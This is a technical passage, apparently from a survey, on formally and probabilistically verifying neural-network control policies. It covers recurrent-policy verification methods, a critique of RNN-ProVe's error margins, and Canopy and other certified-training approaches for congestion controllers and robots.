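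An adversary can make rare windows frequent. Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *CCLab*, trained an adversary to harm a congestion controller by varying a link's capacity, within limits such as how abruptly the capacity could change. Two controllers that use learning, Orca and Canopy, were more robust than four conventional ones, but still lost 12 and 7 per cent of their bandwidth utilisation. The conventional controllers lost 17 to 30 per cent.

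The natural value of p is irrelevant if an attacker can disturb the measurements. At ten decisions a second, one outlying reading per second is enough to keep every ten-entry window outside C, so the conditional guarantee never applies. With a monitor and a verified fallback, every action is still acceptable, but the attacker has effectively turned off the learned policy. The engineer should therefore choose a fallback that can run for hours.

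### A statement for the toy policy

People who rely on a conditional guarantee need to know when it applies and what happens when it doesn't. Suppose the engineer has logged 3,000 independent one-hour runs of the toy system, and six of them contain a fall of more than 0.3. The observed rate is 0.2 per cent of runs. With six events instead of none, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is about 11.8/n instead of 3/n, which gives 0.4 per cent. If the system also has a monitor that shuts the valve after such a fall, the engineer could write:

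Let x1 and x2 be the last two recorded readings, each between 0 and 1. The policy sets the valve opening to u = 0.3 + x2 − x1. In exact arithmetic, this meets the requirement u ≥ 0 whenever the reading falls by at most 0.3. Larger falls do occur, and they make u negative, as low as −0.7. Before each action, the deployed controller checks the two readings and sets u to 0 if the reading fell by more than 0.3, so it never commands a negative opening. We have not shown that shutting the valve after such a fall is safe for the equipment. We estimate with 95 per cent confidence that at most 0.4 per cent of one-hour runs in ordinary use at this site contain a fall of more than 0.3. This estimate does not apply to other sites, other sensors, or readings that someone deliberately disturbs.

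## Policies with recurrent memory

A recurrent policy has no window of fixed length. It reads one observation at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each decision to the next. In the simplest design, the new hidden state is

hₜ = ReLU(W xₜ + V hₜ₋₁ + b),

where xₜ is the newest observation, W and V are matrices of weights, and b is a vector of constants. A further layer turns hₜ into an action. Since hₜ depends on hₜ₋₁, which depends on xₜ₋₁ and hₜ₋₂, every observation since the start of the run can affect the action.

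A recurrent version of the toy policy could compare the newest reading with a running average h of the earlier ones:

u = 0.3 + xₜ − hₜ₋₁, followed by hₜ = 0.9hₜ₋₁ + 0.1xₜ.

A reading from 30 steps ago still makes up about 0.4 per cent of this average, so no window contains everything the policy uses.

The coverage argument still works if the box has a range for the hidden state as well as for the observation. Sensors and clipping can keep an observation in range, but the range of the hidden state has to be derived from the network's own arithmetic. This is easy in the toy example. If h starts between 0 and 1, it stays there, because each new value is a weighted average of two numbers in that range. The lowest action over the box is −0.7, at a reading of 0 and an average of 1. If readings change by at most 0.2 per step, this pair cannot occur, because the average drops to 0.82 or lower while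 the reading falls from 1 to 0. The lowest action in any run is therefore about −0.52. The requirement u ≥ 0 fails in real runs too, because the average lags behind a falling reading.

Some designs limit the hidden state automatically. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common type of memory cell, computes each new value as a weighted average of the old value and a tanh output, so its values stay between −1 and 1 if they start there. A proof over this box of hidden states needs only one copy of the network and covers runs of any length, but false alarms are possible, as with a box of windows. Memory built from ReLUs may have no upper limit.

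### Unrolling the network

Unrolling replaces the memory with copies of the network. The first copy reads the first observation and passes its hidden state to the second copy, which reads the second observation, and so on. Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues proved in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (2019) that n copies joined this way give the same output as the recurrent network on every sequence of n observations. The unrolled network has no memory, so an ordinary verifier can handle it. If the verifier is exact, its answer is exact for n steps but does not cover step n + 1.

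A query about a policy with a window needs only one copy of the network, but an unrolled query about the hundredth decision of a recurrent policy needs a hundred copies. Such lengths are realistic. For example, in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, Zhang, Shinn and colleagues studied networks that run for 110 steps and model how people and animals judge the direction of moving dots. Both exact and approximate verification are difficult at that depth, but the researchers made progress because the networks' inputs stay in one phase of the experiment for a long time, which makes it easier to find sets that the hidden state does not leave during that phase.

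An engineer can also limit the number of copies by resetting the hidden state at regular intervals. If the reset comes after every ten decisions, queries with one to ten copies cover all the decisions in a run of any length. However, the policy loses all memory of earlier inputs at each reset.

### Passing bounds from step to step

Hosseini and colleagues use a method they call bound propagation through time, which avoids unrolling. It starts with ranges for the environment's state and the hidden state, computes their ranges after one step, and uses those to compute the next. As in other step-by-step calculations, any looseness in the ranges carries over to later steps.

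Their example has two inputs, p and q, which can take any values between 0 and 1 at each step, and one memory value z, which starts at 0:

y₁ = ReLU(q − p), y₂ = ReLU(p + q), zₜ = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + zₜ₋₁).

Interval bounds put y₁ between 0 and 1 and y₂ between 0 and 2. y₁ − y₂ could then be as high as 1, so the upper bound on z rises by 1 at each step, reaching 3 after three steps. The method can prove that z is at most 2 after two steps, but not after three. In fact, z is always 0 because q − p never exceeds p + q, so y₁ never exceeds y₂, but interval bounds do not capture this relationship.

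An exact alternative is mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which solves systems of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU has a variable that is 0 when the ReLU is off and 1 when it is on. Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023), in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, wrote these constraints recursively, so that each step refers to the hidden state of the step before. This takes fewer variables than unrolling the network. In the later work, Hosseini and colleagues try the quick bounds first and turn to MILP if those fail. They also use the bounds to simplify the MILP problem. In the example, p + q is never negative, so the ReLU in y₂ is always on and needs no 0-or-1 variable.

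Hosseini and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated lunar lander in wind, controlled by a policy with two recurrent layers of 32 units. The table shows how many seconds each method took to decide whether the lander's tilt is guaranteed to be below 9 degrees after a given number of steps.

| Steps | Unrolling | Recursive MILP | Bounds and MILP combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 7 | under 0.1 |
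| 3 | 437 | 27 | 14 |
| 5 | 7,972 | 80 | 50 |
| 6 | no answer in 10,000 | 100 | 72 |
| 10 | no answer in 10,000 | 2,241 | 553 |

At five steps, the combined method is about 160 times as fast as unrolling, and most of that gain comes from the recursive constraints. Hosseini and colleagues say that adding the bounds makes the longer queries about ten times faster, but in their timings the gain from the fourth step onwards is 1.3 to 4 times across all the tilt limits they tested. The bounds alone settled no query beyond the third step. Ten steps cover only a small part of a landing.

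*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* describes a compromise between exact and approximate sets. The user chooses how many unstable neurons to represent exactly, and the method replaces each of the others with a triangle that contains the ReLU's graph. If a neuron's input ranges from α < 0 to β > 0, the triangle's area is −αβ/2. The neurons with the largest triangles stay exact because approximating them would probably add the most error. In the two-neuron network from the first section, g ranges from −6 to 8 and h from −7 to 3, so the areas are 24 and 10.5, and g would stay exact if the user chose only one neuron to represent exactly. The main test had 12 memory units and ran for five steps, with nine unstable neurons by the end. Four of the units belonged to a recurrent network that modeled the physical system, so the results hold for that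 learned model.

### Invariants on the hidden state

A proof without a time limit needs a set of hidden states that no step can leave. In the example with p and q, the set containing only z = 0 is enough. The memory starts at 0, and the next value is also 0 because y₁ − y₂ is never positive. Checking one step therefore proves the property, which bound propagation could not prove for three steps.

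Hosseini and colleagues search for such sets in two ways. The first search starts with the possible starting states and hidden states and adds whatever the next step can reach, until a step adds nothing new. The second starts with every conceivable state and hidden state and applies the step repeatedly until all the results meet the requirement. For the second search, they check the early steps of real runs separately.

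The test task was Cart Pole, a standard task in which a policy moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The pole's angle and the cart's position must always stay within limits. For a policy with two recurrent layers of 16 units, the program proved this for all four angle limits in 5 to 12 seconds each. A policy with one layer of 16 units failed at every limit within three seconds. A policy with one layer of 32 units was much harder to analyse. The program found a proof for the tightest limit in 41 seconds but ran out of time on two looser ones. The first proof already covers those two, since a pole that always stays within the tightest limit also stays within the looser ones.

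Hosseini and colleagues replaced the sines and cosines in the physics equations with piecewise linear approximations. As with OVERT, the proofs apply to the original equations only if the simplified system includes every step those equations allow.

Checking whether something eventually happens was harder. For three policies that should swing a pendulum upright, bound propagation alone settled none of the 12 queries, and three queries ran out of time. The search for loops also becomes less useful with memory, because the hidden state has to repeat as well. Aurora's window soon repeats exactly if it keeps receiving the same observation, but the toy policy's running average may never repeat. If the average starts at 0 and every reading is 1, it goes through 0.1, 0.19, 0.271 and so on, approaching 1 without reaching it. A search for an exact repeat then finds nothing, although the policy's behaviour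 has practically settled.

Some hidden states have no fixed range, but an engineer can bound them as a function of time. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, illustrate this with a memory that adds each new input to its old value and replaces negative results with 0. If every input is between −3 and 3, the memory grows by at most 3 per step, so its value before step t is at most 3(t − 1). Their method turns the memory into an ordinary input with this limit and adds t as another input. In this example, the output cannot reach 16 within five steps, because the memory is at most 12 before the fifth step and the newest input adds at most 3, for a maximum of 15.

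This query contains one copy of the network however many steps it covers. A separate query checks that the proposed limit holds at the start and that each step preserves it. If either query fails, the program adjusts the limit and tries again. Jacoby and colleagues report that, on speaker-recognition networks, this was orders of magnitude faster than unrolling. False alarms are still possible. The limit in this example also grows with t, so it doesn't bound the output for runs of unlimited length.

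### Learning which hidden states occur

RNN-ProVe, the method in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replaces proof with estimation. For a given situation, it estimates what share of the feasible hidden states, meaning those that some real history could produce, would lead the policy to a bad action. It works in three stages:

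1. While the policy trains, a program records each state of the environment together with the policy's hidden state at that moment.
2. These records train a second network, a classifier, which judges whether a given hidden state is feasible in a given state of the environment.
3. The program samples hidden states uniformly from their whole range, discards those that the classifier rejects, runs the policy on the rest, and counts the bad actions.

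The main experiments use a robot that crosses a grid with obstacles and sees only the neighbouring cells. An action is bad if it leads to a collision. The table gives average results for ten trained policies per grid, with a million sampled hidden states. The exact baseline computes the share of violations without sampling but relies on the same classifier.

| Grid | Memory units | Violations without the filter | Violations with the filter | Stated margin of error | Exact baseline |
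|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 4 | 23.87% | 1.42% | 1.00 points | 1.43% in 216 seconds |
| 8 × 8 | 8 | 21.24% | 13.37% | 1.05 points | 13.01% in 1,051 seconds |
| 16 × 16 | 12 | 4.94% | 0.79% | 2.61 points | no result in 45 minutes |

RNN-ProVe took less than 0.03 seconds per estimate, excluding classifier training. On the smallest grid, most of the violations in the unfiltered sample came from hidden states that the classifier rejected. Filtering made much less difference on the 8 × 8 grid, where the policies do seem to react badly to many histories.

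The close match with the baseline shows that the sampling works, but it doesn't test the classifier, which both methods share. Only the 4 × 4 grid was small enough for the feasible hidden states to be determined exactly. This gave 1.44 per cent, so the classifier was accurate there, but its accuracy on the larger grids can't be checked this way.

On the 16 × 16 grid, the margin of error is more than three times the estimate. Taken at face value, this puts the true share between 0 and 3.4 per cent. The margins also exceed the estimates in a second task, in which two robots have to push a box together. The estimates were 1.18 and 1.73 per cent, with margins of 1.76 and 2.12 percentage points, so the true share could be zero in both cases.

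### Where the margin of error comes from

The margin rests on Hoeffding's inequality. If n independent samples each have a value between 0 and 1, the probability that their average differs from the true mean by ε or more is at most 2exp(−2nε²). To keep this probability below δ, one needs

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

RNN-ProVe uses the inequality twice, once to measure how often the classifier is wrong and once to measure how often the policy misbehaves. Suppose the goal is a total error of at most 5 points with 99.9 per cent confidence, and the classifier is wrong on 1 per cent of its test examples. That leaves 4 points, or 2 for each measurement. The permitted 0.1 per cent chance of failure also splits in half, so δ is 0.0005 for each. The number of samples is then

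ln(4000) / (2 × 0.02²) = 8.294 / 0.0008 ≈ 10,368.

The published example gives 10,362, which matches ln(4000) rounded to 8.29. The printed formula has ln(2000) instead, which would give about 9,500.

Each of the two measurements needs 10,368 samples, so the total is about 20,700. The second measurement counts only the hidden states that the classifier accepts. In the grid experiments the classifier accepted 11 to 13 per cent, so the program would have to draw roughly 80,000 to 95,000 hidden states to keep 10,368. This is still fast, but the number of samples grows with the square of the precision. Reducing the sampling error from 2 points to 0.02 points, which a very rare violation might require, takes 10,000 times as many samples.

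### What the theorem bounds

For its results, the RNN-ProVe program divides the number of violations by the number of accepted hidden states. The theorem behind RNN-ProVe bounds a different proportion, the volume of the feasible hidden states that cause violations divided by the volume of all hidden states, feasible or not.

The difference is large in practice. On the 8 × 8 grid, the classifier accepted 110,293 of the million samples, or 11.03 per cent, so violations among accepted states cannot make up 13.37 per cent of all samples. If 13.37 per cent is instead their share of the accepted states, they make up only about 1.5 per cent of all samples. The reported figure is then about 12 points above the quantity in the theorem, while the stated margin is 1.05 points.

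The proportion among accepted states is the more useful of the two, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds its sampling error, but the allowance for the classifier's mistakes has to be larger. Suppose the classifier is wrong about 1 per cent of all hidden states and accepts 11 per cent. In the worst case, one in eleven accepted states was accepted by mistake, which could move the estimate by about 9 percentage points instead of 1. On the 16 × 16 grid, with an error rate of 1.64 per cent and an acceptance rate of 12.7 per cent, the shift could reach 13 points.

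Even this calculation assumes that the classifier's error rate applies to uniformly sampled hidden states. RNN-ProVe measures the rate on held-out examples from the data it collected for the classifier. A classifier can label 99 per cent of those correctly and still do much worse on arbitrary points in the hidden space, where the filter is applied. Hoeffding's inequality also requires independent samples, and hidden states from successive steps of one run are not independent.

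The feasible hidden states may also have no volume. The paper describes them as a lower-dimensional surface within the space of hidden states, and a surface in a three-dimensional room, for example, takes up none of the room's volume. The quantity in the theorem would then be 0 for every policy. A uniform sample would almost never land on the surface, so the accepted samples must be points that the classifier cannot distinguish from feasible ones. The results therefore describe the policy's behaviour around the feasible states, which is informative but differs from the stated definition.

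### Violations that the filter removes

The classifier can also reject a hidden state that a real history produces. If the policy commits a violation in that state, the estimate omits it. On the 16 × 16 grid, the classifier's error rate of 1.64 per cent is about twice the estimated share of violations, so its errors could hide as many violations as the estimate includes.

These mistakes are most likely for histories that training did not include. A sensor fault or a new arrangement of obstacles could lead to hidden states absent from the classifier's training data, and these are also the states where an untested policy is most likely to fail. Exploratory moves during training widen the range of histories, but they are not guaranteed to cover those that occur in deployment. If the records include early stages of training, some of the hidden states come from a network with different weights,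 and the finished policy may never produce them.

Even with an accurate classifier, RNN-ProVe would not measure how often violations happen, because it weights hidden states by volume and not by how often runs visit them. In the recurrent toy policy, when the current reading is 0.5, the action is negative if the running average is above 0.8, which is 20 per cent of its range. If the reading can change by at most 0.2 per step, the average must be between about 0.04 and 0.96, and about 17 per cent of that range is above 0.8. But in a room where the reading almost always stays close to 0.5, the average does too, and the violation almost never occurs.

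An engineer who wants to know how often violations occur can simulate complete runs of the finished policy. This needs no classifier, because every hidden state in a run is feasible. With 10,368 independent runs, Hoeffding's inequality gives 99.95 per cent confidence that the true share of runs containing a violation is within 2 percentage points of the observed share, as long as deployment resembles the simulation. RNN-ProVe is more useful for finding faults that such runs miss, because it also tests hidden states that no recorded run has visited. If it finds a violation, the engineer can search for a run that confirms it.

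## Training a policy to pass over wide ranges

The toy policy fails the requirement u ≥ 0 over the unit square. Besides narrowing the query or adding a monitor, an engineer can change the policy. The earlier variant max(0, 0.3 + x2 − x1) never violates the requirement and acts like the toy policy in every run without missing readings. Proving that it meets the requirement doesn't require any facts about how fast the sensor's reading can change.

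Nobody can write such a correction into a large network by hand, but training can reward the network for passing a verifier's check. *Canopy* does this for congestion control. It first circulated under the name C3, and the figures below come from that version.

### The requirements

Canopy builds on Orca, a controller that combines a neural network with CUBIC. CUBIC computes a limit on how much unacknowledged data the sender may have in transit, and Orca's network adjusts this limit at regular intervals. Raising the limit lets the sender transmit faster.

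The main requirement concerns the last k queueing delays, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and it has two parts:

- if all k delays are between 0.75 and 1, the sending limit must not rise;
- if all k delays are between 0 and 0.25, the sending limit must not fall.

Both parts are stepwise properties over a box of delay histories. The developers also trained a separate controller for robustness, meaning that its sending limit should change by at most 1 per cent if the measured delays change by up to 5 per cent.

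A controller that never changed its sending limit would satisfy all of these requirements but be useless on a link whose capacity varies. Training therefore has to keep the ordinary reward for performance and add the verifier's result to it.

### Scoring the overlap

A yes-or-no answer from a verifier gives training little to work with, because a network that almost passes gets the same answer as one that fails badly. Canopy uses a score between 0 and 1 instead. At each training step, it divides the box of delay histories into five cells and computes interval bounds on the change in the sending limit for each. The score for a cell is the share of the computed interval that the requirement permits:

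score = length of the permitted part / length of the computed interval.

Suppose the limit must not rise, and the bounds on its change over a cell run from −6 to 2 packets. The permitted part runs from −6 to 0, so the score is 6/8, or 0.75. A score of 1 means the bounds prove the requirement for the whole cell. A lower score may result from a real violation or only from relaxation error.

The toy policy shows how the score differs from a proof. Dividing the range of x1 into five strips gives scores of 1, 0.92, 0.75, 0.58 and 0.42 for u ≥ 0. The average is 0.73, but u ≥ 0 is proved only on the first strip.

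The score also has two weaknesses as a training target. It is 0 whenever the computed interval lies wholly outside the permitted outputs, so bounds of 1 to 2 packets and bounds of 100 to 200 packets both score 0. It can also rise when the worst action has not improved. If the network in the example above learned to cut the limit by up to 18 packets while still sometimes raising it by 2, its score would rise from 0.75 to 0.9.

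Canopy averages the scores for the two parts of the requirement and combines the result with the ordinary reward:

total reward = (1 − λ) × ordinary reward + λ × verifier score.

The developers chose λ = 0.25, so an increase of 0.3 in the verifier score offsets a loss of 0.1 in the ordinary reward. They derived this formula from a stricter problem, in which the controller must satisfy the requirement fully and then perform as well as possible. Solving that problem would involve adjusting λ repeatedly and allowing random mixtures of controllers. The developers instead fixed λ and left out the mixtures, so training pushes the controller towards the requirement but doesn't guarantee that the controller meets it.

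The learning algorithm receives the score only as a number for each step. Two networks can choose the same action at a step and receive different scores, because the bounds depend on what each network would do after other delay histories.

### Comparison with Orca

The developers trained on emulated links of constant capacity and tested on 22 recordings of varying capacity. Eighteen were synthetic, with sudden and frequent changes, and four came from real networks. In the tests, they divided the box into 50 cells at every step, which gives tighter bounds than the five used in training. The table shows the range of average results across groups of recordings and buffer sizes.

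| Condition | Cells proved, Canopy | Cells proved, Orca | Steps with all 50 cells proved, Canopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large delays | 54–69% | 24–44% | 50–66% |
| Small delays | 67–75% | 14–43% | 62–71% |

The share of steps with all cells proved was 2.2 to 3.6 times Orca's for large delays and 1.8 to 6.5 times Orca's for small ones. Orca's verifier score fell as its ordinary reward rose during training, so ordinary training doesn't produce this improvement.

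The share of cells proved can be lower than the share of histories that the controller handles correctly, because one bad window or a loose bound is enough to fail a whole cell. If the square were divided into fifty equal strips along x1, the toy policy's requirement could be proved in only 15 of them, or 30 per cent, although the policy behaves acceptably on 75.5 per cent of the square.

The last column of the table is only slightly below the first, so the cells at a step mostly pass or fail together. If the ends of the two ranges come from the same groups of tests, only about 8 to 14 per cent of the cells were proved at steps that were not fully proved. One likely reason is that fifty equal cells can't narrow many delays at once, since cutting each of three delays into four parts already takes 64 cells, so neighbouring cells may have similar bounds. Another likely reason is that the result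 may depend more on the controller's other inputs than on the delay history.

Training for the requirement reduced delays. Canopy's 95th-percentile delay, which only 5 per cent of measurements exceed, was 7 to 38 per cent lower than Orca's on links with small buffers and 29 to 78 per cent lower on links with large ones. With small buffers, Canopy also used slightly more of the link's capacity and lost fewer packets. It used 0.1 per cent more capacity and lost 18 per cent fewer packets on the synthetic recordings, and used 5 per cent more and lost 30 per cent fewer on the real ones. The developers explain that a small buffer overflows quickly, so it helps to stop raising the limit as soon as delays grow.

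With large buffers and highly variable capacity, Canopy used 7.5 per cent less of the link than Orca. The developers attribute this to the requirement itself, because the rule against lowering the limit applies only once delays fall below 0.25, so the controller waits for the queue to drain before it speeds up. A different threshold might remove this loss, but a perfect verifier would not.

Giving the verifier more weight reduced delays further, but it also reduced link use. Compared with λ = 0.25, λ = 0.5 lowered delays by 32 per cent and link use by 8.2 per cent, while λ = 0.75 lowered delays by 42 per cent and link use by 10.1 per cent.

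Training with one cell instead of five made the bounds so loose that the 95th-percentile delay was 1.88 times as high. Ten cells gave delays 27 per cent lower than five did, but again reduced link use. More cells also slow training, from 29.6 epochs per second for Orca to 17.7 with one cell, 6.2 with five and 3.4 with ten.

With Canopy's controller trained for robustness, up to 81 per cent of cells passed verification on real recordings and 68 per cent on synthetic ones. All 50 cells passed at 44 to 70 per cent of steps, compared with fewer than 5 per cent for Orca. Adding random errors of up to 5 per cent to the measured delays cut Orca's link use by as much as 18 per cent and Canopy's by at most 2 per cent.

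### One step at a time

Canopy's bounds cover many delay histories but fix all the controller's other inputs, along with the previous sending limit and CUBIC's latest proposal, at the values observed at the current step. A proof at one step therefore shows that, given those values, no history of large delays would make the controller raise its limit. The other inputs change at the next step, so a new proof is needed.

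A perfect score on every test recording would therefore not satisfy the acceptance premise of the coverage argument. A version of the toy policy might also take the outdoor temperature as an input and give negative actions only on hot days. Tests on cool days would then prove every cell at every step, but a violation could still occur on the first hot day. As with Pensieve, covering every run requires a range for each of the other inputs. Canopy's actual scores are also well below 100 per cent, and the bounds left at least one cell unproved at 29 to 50 per cent of steps.

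Fixing the other inputs also creates impossible windows. The developers evaluated both parts of the main requirement at every step, whatever the real delays were. When the queue was almost empty, the check for large delays combined invented histories of long delays with the measured values of the other inputs. That combination may never occur on any link, but the controller's reward depended on how it would react to it.

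A robustness proof for a single step is easier to interpret, because it concerns small errors in the delays the controller actually measured. If the bounds prove the property for all 50 cells, an error of up to 5 per cent in those delays could not have moved the sending limit by more than 1 per cent at that step.

### Certified training in 2026

The usual way to train a network to pass verification is to search for counterexamples, add them to the training data and train again. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) note that this method often needs a carefully chosen starting network and may produce a network that is hard to verify. They describe an alternative, certified training, which adjusts the network's weights to improve the verifier's bounds directly.

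Suppose the requirement is that some quantity g must be positive throughout a region. The program divides the region into boxes and computes a lower bound on g in each. The loss for a box, which training tries to reduce, is

max(0, −lower bound).

If training can't raise a box's bound above zero, the program splits that box, as in branch and bound. Positive bounds in all the final boxes prove that the requirement holds throughout the region, whereas Canopy's bounds hold only around the states it visits.

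This loss also avoids both weaknesses of the overlap score. It grows with the size of the possible violation, and widening the interval in the permitted direction doesn't reduce it. The bounds come from ordinary matrix operations, so the program can calculate how each weight affects them and adjust it. In a test with a simulated quadrotor moving in two dimensions, a model produced by certified training was five times as fast to verify as one trained on counterexamples. This figure doesn't indicate how well the quadrotor flew.

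Shen and Chou trained policies for robots that push an object or fly, adding a penalty for the total width of the sets of states that the robot could reach from slightly uncertain starting points. Predicting many steps ahead made training unstable at first, so they began with one step and gradually added more. Across 1,000 random starting sets, the reachable sets were much tighter than with ordinary training, with "only slight degradation" in performance.

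Shen and Chou's penalty rewards predictability rather than safety, since a robot that always drives into the same wall has a small reachable set. To avoid obstacles, they use the computed sets again when planning the robot's movements. All the planners they compared did about equally well with small or no disturbances, but with large ones, certified models with set-based planning succeeded more often than ordinary models with ordinary planning.

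No matter how training uses the bounds, the guarantee has to come from a check on the finished network. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) makes this check an explicit acceptance test. After training, a solver holds the weights fixed and searches for a proof that the controller is stable. If it finds none, the engineer can train again with a penalty proportional to the remaining violation.

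The finished controller may also pass verification over only part of the intended region. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) trains the controller on disturbances chosen to cause violations, to enlarge the region where the requirement holds. It then uses α,β-CROWN and bisection to find how large a region it can verify.

Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, train a controller together with a measure of distance under which any two trajectories of the system move closer to each other. Interval bounds on the distance measure provide the proof about the controller. The guarantee covers whole runs, so it needs a model of the system, which Canopy's stepwise requirements do not.

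### The effect of impossible windows

Training over a whole box can change what a policy does in ordinary runs, even if the only violations are at windows that never occur. Suppose the toy policy has two adjustable weights, b and c:

u = b + c(x2 − x1),

with b = 0.3 and c = 1 at the start. Over the unit square, the lower bound on u is b − c = −0.7, so the loss is 0.7. Raising b and lowering c reduce this loss equally fast. If training follows only this loss, it changes both at the same rate and stops at b = c = 0.65. The policy now passes over the whole square, but when the reading is steady it opens the valve to 0.65 instead of 0.3.

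The ordinary reward would discourage this change, but some drawback would remain. If b has to stay at 0.3, the policy passes over the square only if c is at most 0.3, so it reacts to changes less than a third as strongly as before. If the policy only had to pass over the windows that obey the limit of 0.2 per step, c could be as high as 1.5.

The drawback comes from this policy's limited form, and the ReLU in max(0, 0.3 + x2 − x1) avoids it. A large network is much more flexible than a policy with two weights, so impossible windows may do it little harm if training finds such a solution.

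The evidence for real controllers is indirect. Chen and colleagues, who tested Canopy and Orca with an adversary, also directly altered the smallest round-trip time, one of the controllers' inputs. Such changes can produce combinations of inputs that no link would cause. With errors of up to 50 per cent, link use fell by 3 per cent for Canopy and 8 per cent for Orca, compared with 10 per cent for Vegas and 15 per cent for BBR, two conventional controllers. This suggests that training over wide ranges makes controllers more robust, even to errors much larger than those Canopy trained on.

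The comparison can't show which part of the training helped. Canopy differs from Orca in its requirements as well as in the range of histories it trains on, and a rule against raising the limit during long delays might help even if the training included no impossible windows. The tests also used Canopy's own set of recordings and the buffer size both controllers had trained on.

Training only on possible windows can also improve robustness. Chen and colleagues retrained Orca on difficult capacity patterns that their adversary had found. Real packets crossed an emulated link, so every training history was one that a link could produce. Orca's use of the link under adversarial conditions rose from 85.5 to 91.7 per cent, and its performance in ordinary conditions changed by less than 1 per cent. Unlike certified training, this retraining gives no bounds on untested histories.

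*Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) reports a less favourable result for Sage, another learned congestion controller, which reads 69 inputs. On a fast link with occasional packet loss, Sage's throughput was 94 per cent below BBR's. Further training on difficult conditions closed only part of this gap and lowered Sage's throughput in normal conditions. Hè and colleagues explain that Sage uses the same weights in all situations, so a correction for one affects the others. Training on impossible histories could therefore also worsen performance on possible ones.

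Hè and colleagues also object to changing a controller's inputs freely. For Sage, this can produce an input window that shows full link use and heavy queue losses on an uncongested link, which no real queue could cause. They instead search for difficult network conditions and leave the controller's weights unchanged. Simple rules then correct the controller's action in the risky situations found by the search. Across three controllers, including Pensieve, the search found conditions in which performance was 43 to 64 per cent below that of an existing method. The first set of rules closed 79 to 85 per cent of these gaps. The rules come from tested conditions, so they aren't a proof either.

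To isolate the effect of impossible windows, one could train two copies of a controller with the same requirement and the same weight on the verifier's score, one over the full box and the other over only the windows that obey proved constraints. Any difference in ordinary performance would come from the excluded windows.

An engineer who has proved such a constraint can use it in training just as in a query. With the limit of 0.2, the toy policy already passes, so the loss is 0 and training doesn't change the policy. The policy therefore keeps bad reactions to inputs outside the constraint that training over the full square would have removed, such as the negative action when the software records a lost reading as 0.
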